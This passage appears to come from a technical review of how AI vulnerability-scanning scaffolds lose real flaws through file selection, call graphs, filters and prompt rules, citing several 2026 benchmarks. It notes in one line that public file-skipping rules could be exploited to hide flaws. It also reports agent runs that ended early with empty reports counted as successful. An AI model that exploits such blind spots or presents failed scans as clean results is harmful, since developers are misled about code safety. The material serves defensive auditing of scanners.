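Requiring agreement also discards the hard flaws that repeated runs are meant to catch. If a team kept only reports that appeared in at least two of three runs, it would keep a flaw with p = 0.5 half the time. It would keep Heelan's flaw, with p = 0.08, less than 2 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent if it read every report.

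## Can a scaffold make an agent miss flaws it would have found?

A scaffold can make an agent miss a flaw by skipping the file that contains it or by deleting the agent's report of it afterwards. In either case, the user usually sees only a report with no findings. In one benchmark, DeepSec's rules for picking files left out every relevant file for 52 of 108 known flaws. In another experiment, models that rechecked their own reports discarded about a tenth of the real defects they had found.

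Suppose an agent scans the medical-records service described earlier and reports nothing. There are three possible reasons:

- The code is clean, because shared code elsewhere checks who owns each record.
- The agent read `show_record` and `fetch_record` and wrongly judged them safe.
- The flaw never reached the model, or the model reported it and a later step removed the report.

The empty report looks the same in all three cases. A better model helps when the agent misjudges the code, but not when the scaffold loses the flaw. Narrow skills and unhelpful added context can also make the agent miss flaws, but the model can still read the code then.

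### Thirteen ways to lose a flaw

In *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet*, Evron (2026) looked for flaws that 12 open-source scanning tools miss because of their scaffolds. The tools include OpenAI's Codex Security, Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Vercel's DeepSec, and tools from Cisco, Visa and Capital One. Some analyse the code themselves, some run Semgrep or CodeQL, and others give a model file tools and little else. Evron maintains two of the 12, OpenAnt and raptor, and examined those most closely.

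Evron picked one version of each tool and read the source code of every stage. If a loss depended on how a stage behaved when it ran, Evron ran that stage alone on a planted input, without the model, and inspected everything the tool produced. Only two results involved a model.

Evron calls a loss silent if nothing the user receives reveals it. This covers the report, the comment on a code change, the exit status and any output file named in the documentation, but not console messages or logs. To disclose a loss, one of these outputs must name the skipped item or include a count of skipped items that rose because of it. OpenAnt skips Python test files by default but records how many in its results file, so that loss is not silent. When it skipped a file with no extension, it reported a total one file lower without showing that it had skipped anything, so that loss was silent.

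The table sorts Evron's 13 points of loss by where they occur.

| Where | Points of loss | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting code | Unrecognised file types; keywords in a path or file; code the parser cannot read; deleted or unchanged files when the tool scans only a code change; rules that never run | Rivian's ai-sast skipped every file whose path contained "log", including `auth/login.py` |
| Linking functions | Calls with an unexpected number of arguments; project functions that share a name with a built-in one; unrecognised entry points | OpenAnt treated background tasks that a framework starts as unused code and removed them |
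| Limits and caches | Cut-offs at a file, size or time limit; reuse of old results | Capital One's VulnHunter, when told to resume, skipped any repository that already had results, even if the code had changed since |
| Checking and merging | Findings that fail a second check; comments that switch off a warning; old results that override new ones | In DeepSec, a flaw that returned after a repair merged into its old record and kept the status "fixed" |

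A tool can miss a flaw even after reading the file that contains it, because it misses a link between functions. It builds a call graph and treats any function with no route from an entry point as unreachable by an attacker. If the graph is missing a connection, the tool discards live code as dead.

Evron also gave six of the tools the same Python file, which contained a flaw that visitors to a running web service could reach. All six excluded the file when selecting code for their model to review. Four excluded it because its name had no extension, and the other two because of rules about test folders and generated code. Only Visa's tool listed the exclusion in its report. When the same flaw was in an ordinary file, all six selected it. Evron ran only the file selection, so a model with file tools might still have found the excluded file.

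Someone who wanted to hide a flaw on purpose could also take advantage of such rules, since many of them are public.

Evron chose the tools as illustrations and makes no claim about how common these losses are. Six of the 13 were silent in only one tool each, and three more were silent in only two. The maintainers of several tools, including OpenAnt, raptor and ai-sast, have since made repairs.

### How many flaws the rules cost

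Tal, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work*, measured such losses on 108 flaws in 20 web applications. Some of the flaws were already in deliberately insecure demonstration programs, and the researchers planted others with an AI coding assistant. They confirmed each flaw with a working attack. The researchers all work for Snyk, whose static analyser found the most flaws, 89, but the figures below do not depend on that comparison.

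DeepSec chooses files by pattern matching before any model runs. The table shows the number of flaws for which DeepSec selected at least one file on the path from the attacker's input to the dangerous operation.

| Language | Known flaws | Flaws with a file selected |
|---|---|---|
| Java | 12 | 12 |
| JavaScript and TypeScript | 30 | 23 |
| Go | 32 | 11 |
| Python | 34 | 10 |
| Total | 108 | 56 |

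With Claude Opus 5, DeepSec found 37 of the 56. Neither of the models tested found a flaw whose files DeepSec had left out, so even a perfect model would probably have found no more than 56. The Conduit experiments also used DeepSec, so they probably missed flaws in files that the patterns skipped, although the patterns cover Conduit's language, TypeScript, fairly well.

A failed run can also produce an empty report, which a team could mistake for a clean result. With GPT-5.6 Sol, DeepSec reported nothing on 16 of the 20 applications and found one known flaw in total, although every run counted as successful. The typical run took 4 turns, compared with 116 for Opus 5. The records do not show why. The model was evidently capable of the work, because it found many flaws through DeepSec on Conduit.

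A written rule can make an agent miss flaws, just as skipping a file can. The prompt for Claude Code's built-in `/security-review` command excludes flaws in which crafted text makes a pattern search run almost endlessly. It also instructs the agent to report open redirects and prototype pollution only with extremely high confidence. In an open redirect, a link on a trusted site sends visitors to an address the attacker chose. In prototype pollution, an attacker's input changes the defaults that objects in a JavaScript program share.

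The test set had 20 flaws in these three classes, and Opus 5 found 9 of them with the built-in prompt. When Tal and colleagues replaced that prompt with their own general audit prompt, it found those 9 and 7 more. The two prompts did about equally well outside these classes. On the 19 applications where both prompts ran, the general prompt found 93 of 105 flaws and the built-in one found 83. The general prompt also cost 37 per cent less.

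Precision was 75 per cent with the built-in prompt and 73 per cent with the general one, although the restrictions should at least have made the reports more accurate. The comparison may be unfair to the built-in prompt, because these applications contain real examples of the restricted classes. In ordinary code, more of the reports in those classes might be false or unimportant. Each prompt was also run only once, and the two runs were about a month apart.

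### What filters are for and what they discard

Scaffolds filter reports because every false one takes up a reviewer's time. According to *Refute-or-Promote* (2026), curl closed its bug bounty, which paid people for reporting flaws, after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5 per cent. In March 2026 HackerOne, a company that runs such programmes, paused its Internet Bug Bounty because it had too many submissions to review.

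Companies that scan their own code have the same problem. Cloudflare's scanner had produced 20,799 raw candidates by June 2026, and 12,057 passed its first checks. After Cloudflare added findings from another tool, merged duplicates and removed low-risk cases, its engineers had 7,245 to deal with. The company has not said how many of the discarded candidates were real flaws.

A filter can keep false reports or discard real ones, but users see only the first kind of mistake. The losses also add up, because a flaw has to pass every step. If a scaffold has four steps and each keeps 90 per cent of the real flaws that reach it, about a third are lost by the end (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66 remain).

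Galea Curmi and Wilde measured how often models reject true reports in the revalidation step, where each model rechecks its own reports. For 12 of their 24 models, they put the dropped reports through the same later checks as the others. The models had explicitly rejected 1,232 reports, of which the later checks judged 680 (55%) to be true, 541 false and 11 uncertain.

The true loss is smaller because a model often rejected one report of a defect but kept another of the same defect. Counting each defect once per run, the models kept 3,979 real defects and lost 455, or about 10 per cent. These figures include ordinary bugs as well as security flaws. The audit also added 27 defects to the researchers' list, each confirmed by a working proof.

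Some models were much better at this than others. The table shows five of them. The false-report rate covers only security flaws.

| Model | Real defects kept after revalidation | False-report rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.2% | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 93.0% | 15.8% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.2% | 15.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 79.4% | 30.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (August version) | 77.4% | 5.5% |

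GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro ended with almost the same false-report rate, but DeepSeek V4 Pro discarded more than a fifth of its real defects in the process. A team therefore can't judge from a low false-report rate whether its filter is accurate or just strict. DeepSeek V4 Flash discarded nearly as many real defects and still let through many false reports.

### When security scaffolds say less or more

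*Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whole scaffolds on 265 real code changes that had introduced a flaw into projects such as Firefox and OpenSSL. The agent received the change and the repository, and got credit only if it explained the flaw's cause. GPT-5.6 Sol ran once in ordinary Codex and once in Codex Security, with the same reasoning effort.

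| Outcome | Ordinary Codex | Codex Security |
|---|---|---|
| Found the flaw | 148 | 126 |
| Reported only other problems | 76 | 67 |
| Reported nothing | 41 | 72 |

Codex Security returned 31 more empty reports. It made 22 fewer correct diagnoses but produced only 9 fewer non-empty reports that missed the flaw, and it cost about five times as much. The experiment can't show whether its agent never suspected those flaws or suspected them and didn't report them.

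Anthropic's Defending Code scaffold instead raised the recall of Claude Opus 5.5 by 7.7 percentage points on the tasks it completed, at about ten times the typical cost. It also found six flaws that no general-purpose agent in the study had found, but each was in a report with more than a dozen findings. A reviewer would have had to read all of those findings to reach the right one.

Filters also lose flaws when they judge several reports together. Web scanners often merge their detections into a few alerts, so a real SQL injection through one form field may share an alert with a false one through another field. A model that gives one verdict per alert must keep both or drop both. In *Case-Level Verification in Scanner–LLM Cascades*, Sun, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested this on two practice applications, where a scanner had merged 91 detections into about 30 alerts. With one verdict per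 alert, the best setting removed 42.9 per cent of the false detections and found 51.7 per cent of the real flaws. Separate verdicts for each detection did slightly better, at 47.6 and 55.2 per cent. A prompt that explained where to look for evidence raised the share of real flaws found to 62.1 per cent.

A filter does not always reduce recall. *The Model Proposes, the Code Disposes* (2026) tested an agent that simulates attacks, with and without its verification stage. Recall was 0.25 with the stage and 0.20 without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Only 19 distinct flaws remained after duplicates were removed, so the test would have missed any small loss. The verification stage did remove false reports and correct severity ratings. One run without it lost a real finding because another rule misfired and nothing corrected the mistake.

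### Reporting what the scaffold skipped

Evron recommends that the report itself list every skipped file, function and finding, with the reason. Scaffolds should also record errors, time-outs and unreadable replies as "not analysed". Three of the 12 tools accepted the model's verdict only in a fixed format and treated any other reply as "no vulnerability".

Cloudflare ran into a similar problem when error messages from a model provider arrived as ordinary text, which makes a failed run look like a clean one. It advises checking the text of each response, and its scanner repeats any search that ends with no findings. The Conduit experiment also lost reports in this way, with 118 dropping out because the model's verdict on them was missing, in addition to the 1,232 that were rejected. The published counts imply that 97 of the 118 described real defects, a higher share than among the rejected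 reports.

Some tools already disclose gaps in their coverage. Codex Security reported partial coverage on 3 to 7 of Snyk's 20 applications, depending on the model. Teams can use these notices to decide where to look again, but none of these studies measured how many more flaws teams find with them.

### Keeping unresolved candidates

A scaffold can also rank doubtful code and reports last instead of deleting them. This costs more early in a scan. OpenAnt's analysis removes 96.4 per cent of functions before any model runs, so sending all of them to a model would multiply the cost of a scan. Evron suggests having a model check a sample of the removed code, but the study does not measure how many flaws that would recover.

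Keeping doubtful reports takes less work, and the Conduit audit gives a rough idea of how much. A reviewer who read all 1,232 rejected reports would have found 455 more real defects, or one for every 2.7 reports. Many teams would accept that rate, although some of the defects were ordinary bugs and maintainers might not think all of them worth fixing. Cloudflare keeps a separate category for plausible findings that someone needs to reproduce by hand.

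Evron also advises using agreement between tools to rank findings, not to reject them. raptor downgraded any finding that only the model supported, yet it reported findings that the model had called merely "suspicious", so the model's more confident findings were more likely to disappear. Agreement among models is weak evidence anyway. *Refute-or-Promote* describes a case in which more than 80 agents, including some assigned to argue against it, unanimously endorsed a supposed flaw in OpenSSL. A single practical test showed that the flaw did not exist.

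Running a test is a better way to reject a report, as the results for memory flaws showed. *MobileCybench* (2026) extends this to flaws that don't cause a crash. It provides 495 probes for 13 Android apps, and each probe checks whether an attack has broken a particular security rule. The system replays a reported attack and records which probes it triggers. Because the probes check for broken rules rather than known flaws, they can also confirm new flaws, and the work uncovered 23. However, someone has to write the probes for each app, and a report that triggers none may still be right if no probe covers the rule the attack breaks.

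### Planting known flaws

A team can test its scaffold by planting a flaw in a copy of its own code and checking that the scan reports it. The team then repeats the test with the same flaw in other languages, folders and file types, and in both full scans and scans of single changes. If the flaw is just as reachable but the scan no longer reports it, the scaffold caused the miss. Evron ran this kind of test by comparing the Python file that six tools dropped with an ordinary file containing the same flaw. These tests don't need a list of known flaws, and a model can't have memorised code that the team has just written.

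These tests work especially well for steps that involve no model, such as file selection. Such a step gives the same answer every time, so a single planted flaw in each kind of location is enough to expose a bad rule. The test takes almost no compute because the model doesn't have to run. Testing steps that involve a model requires several flaws and repeated runs.

Recording the stage at which a scaffold misses each flaw helps a team decide what to fix first. In Snyk's test of DeepSec with Opus 5, file selection missed 52 of the 108 flaws, and later stages missed another 19. A team with those results should fix file selection before paying for a stronger model.

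Planted flaws are less reliable as a measure of overall recall. If a scaffold finds 14 of 20, its true rate on flaws of that kind could plausibly be between 46 and 88 per cent. Planted flaws may also be easier or harder to find than natural ones. Models helped plant some of the flaws in Snyk's test, and models from the same families then searched for them, which could have made those flaws easier to recognise. Tal and colleagues could not check this because they had not recorded which model planted which flaw.
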